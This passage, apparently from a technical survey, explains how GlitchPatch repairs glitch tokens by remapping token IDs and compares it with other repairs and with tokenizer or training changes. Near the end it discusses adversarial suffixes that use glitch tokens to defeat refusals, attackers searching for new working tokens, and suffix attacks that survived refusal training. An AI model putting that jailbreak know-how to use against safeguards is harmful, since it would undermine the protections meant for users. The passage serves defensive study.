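*GlitchPatch* edits the tokenizer's output and leaves the merge rules unchanged. It replaces the ID of each known glitch token with the IDs of other tokens that spell the same string. Suppose the toy model mishandles "hen" (ID 5) but handles "h" + "en" (IDs 1 and 4) correctly. *GlitchPatch* changes 5 to 1, 4 wherever it appears in the final sequence. "Then" still reaches the model as ID 6, because the tokenizer can still use "hen" as an intermediate step.

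To choose a replacement, the program maps the string's possible splits in the same kind of diagram that Geh and colleagues used. Each path through the diagram is a candidate and can use any normal token in the vocabulary, including ones that BPE would not have used to build the glitch token. Restricting the paths to the glitch token's merge history lowered the fix rate on Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50% to 73.82%.

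Testing every path would take too long, so the program estimates how likely each is to fail:

estimate = sum of the tokens' failure rates + 0.5 × sum of the adjacent pairs' failure rates + 0.02 × number of added tokens

The failure rates come from three short tests of each token and each pair. Pairs matter because two tokens that work well separately may not work well together. Ignoring pairs lowered the fix rate by almost 6 percentage points.

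The program then takes the eight candidates with the lowest estimates and tests them in complete prompts. A candidate must pass one test each of repetition, spelling and length. Twelve further tests determine its usefulness:

utility = tests fixed / 12 − 2 × tests broken / tests passed before − 0.02 × added tokens / 8

Suppose the model passed four of the twelve tests with the original token, and two replacements remain.

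| Replacement | Tests fixed | Tests broken | Added tokens | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.583 − 0.500 − 0.003 = 0.08 |
| Three pieces | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.417 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.41 |

The program chooses the three pieces, even though they fix fewer tests, because the formula penalises breaking something that worked. The utility must be above 0.05, and the winning candidate must then pass four new tests. If it fails any, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, because repeated attempts could produce a pass by luck.

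GlitchPatch, which chooses a repair for each glitch token individually, fixed 85% to 89% of them in three models. Cutting every glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only 48% to 54%.

### Comparing the repairs

Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same ten models. The table gives averages, except for broken tokens, where it gives the total out of about 1.58 million normal tokens.

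| Method | Changes | Glitch tokens fixed (%) | Normal tokens broken | Preparation (hours) | Slowdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | MLP values | 24.63 | 382 | 2.19 | about 9.2 |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39 | 182 | 4.28 | 0 |
| GlitchCleaner | Added adapter | 70.73 | 713 | 10.41 | about 1.0 |
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs | 85.10 | 0 | 0.89 | under 0.1 |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model, from 80.50% to 91.04%. The zero in its row follows from the design. The researchers tested each normal token by itself, and no replacement rule applies to these tokens, so the model receives the same input as before. The other methods also did little damage (GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one normal token in 2,000), so the fix rate is the more important difference.

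Replacing a glitch token in a prompt can still change the model's answer. Of the seven answers that changed in Tang and colleagues' benchmark tests, five became right and two became wrong. The replacement also makes that part of the prompt non-canonical, but the share of unsafe replies fell in the safety test described earlier.

The comparison probably favours GlitchPatch somewhat. Tang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and got lower repair rates than the original papers report. For Llama-3.1-8B, they measured a repair rate of 68.07% for GlitchCleaner, while Fan and colleagues report 95.09%. The tests of spelling and length don't explain the gap, because GlitchCleaner's average fell to 68.3% when Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that failed repetition. GlitchPatch also selects its replacements using differently worded tests of the same three abilities that the final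 evaluation measures.

The repairs rank in the same order on the three more realistic tasks described earlier. Without a repair, the models were right 45.2% of the time on average. GlitchProber raised this to 46.8%, GlitchEdit to 51.9%, GlitchCleaner to 57.9% and GlitchPatch to 67.8%.

GlitchPatch can't repair 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can replace. It also changes only the input, so it can't help a model that reads its input correctly but fails to produce a token. Its list of replacements works for only one version of one model, so a developer has to rebuild it after fine-tuning. Rebuilding the list took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors. If the server re-encodes text as a defence, it must do so before GlitchPatch runs, or it will undo the replacements.

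These repairs could weaken suffixes that depend on glitch tokens, but an attacker who can query the repaired system could search again for tokens that still work. None of the repairs removes a model's tendency to follow a suffix made of normal tokens.

### Changing the tokenizer or the training

A developer who is still planning a model can avoid many glitch tokens by fitting the tokenizer on the model's own training data. The best evidence is Land and Bartolo's comparison of GPT-NeoX with OLMo, which reused GPT-NeoX's tokenizer on different data and had many more under-trained tokens. But the developer then has to settle the training data before building the tokenizer, and can't reuse one from an older model. Matching the data also doesn't remove unused intermediate pieces, like "en" in the toy vocabulary.

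Pruning can remove these leftovers. Before training, a developer can encode the data, count the tokens and exclude any that hardly occur. The model then trains on the resulting splits from the start and doesn't have to adapt to them later. The tokenizer can still use an excluded token as an intermediate step in merging, as GlitchPatch does, and split it only if it would appear in the final sequence. Pruning after training is much riskier if it also deletes the merge rules, since doing so broke nearly a tenth of Llama's normal tokens.

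Training on varied splits addresses unfamiliar token sequences, not rare tokens. Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that BPE-dropout during fine-tuning might teach models to refuse re-split requests. Later results from Steger and colleagues and from Ghosh and Jyothi are mixed and concern other tasks. Varied splits also increase the number of tokens in the training text. At the dropout rate used above, "then" averages 2.8 tokens instead of one.

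Adding more ordinary examples of refusals is unlikely to be enough. Jain and colleagues continued training Alpaca-7B on data in which a fifth of the examples paired a harmful request with a refusal. The success rate fell to 89% for plain harmful requests but stayed at 95% for those with a suffix. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it repeated the same words in reply to almost everything. They did not include suffixes in the training because finding one could take hours.

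Models that read bytes directly have no learned merges. Each text has exactly one byte sequence, so there are no alternative splits to exploit and no rare words with their own embeddings. However, Rajaraman and colleagues noted that using bytes makes the input longer and performance worse in practice. "Tenthen" takes two tokens in the toy vocabulary but seven bytes. Attention compares each position with itself and all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons rises from 3 to 28.

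Byte-level models would still need control tokens to separate turns, could still produce invalid text, and would receive different bytes for characters that look alike. Byte values that never occur in UTF-8 would also remain untrained. Using smaller units would not necessarily stop triggers found by search either, since one of Wallace and colleagues' triggers partly transferred to a model that processes words as characters.
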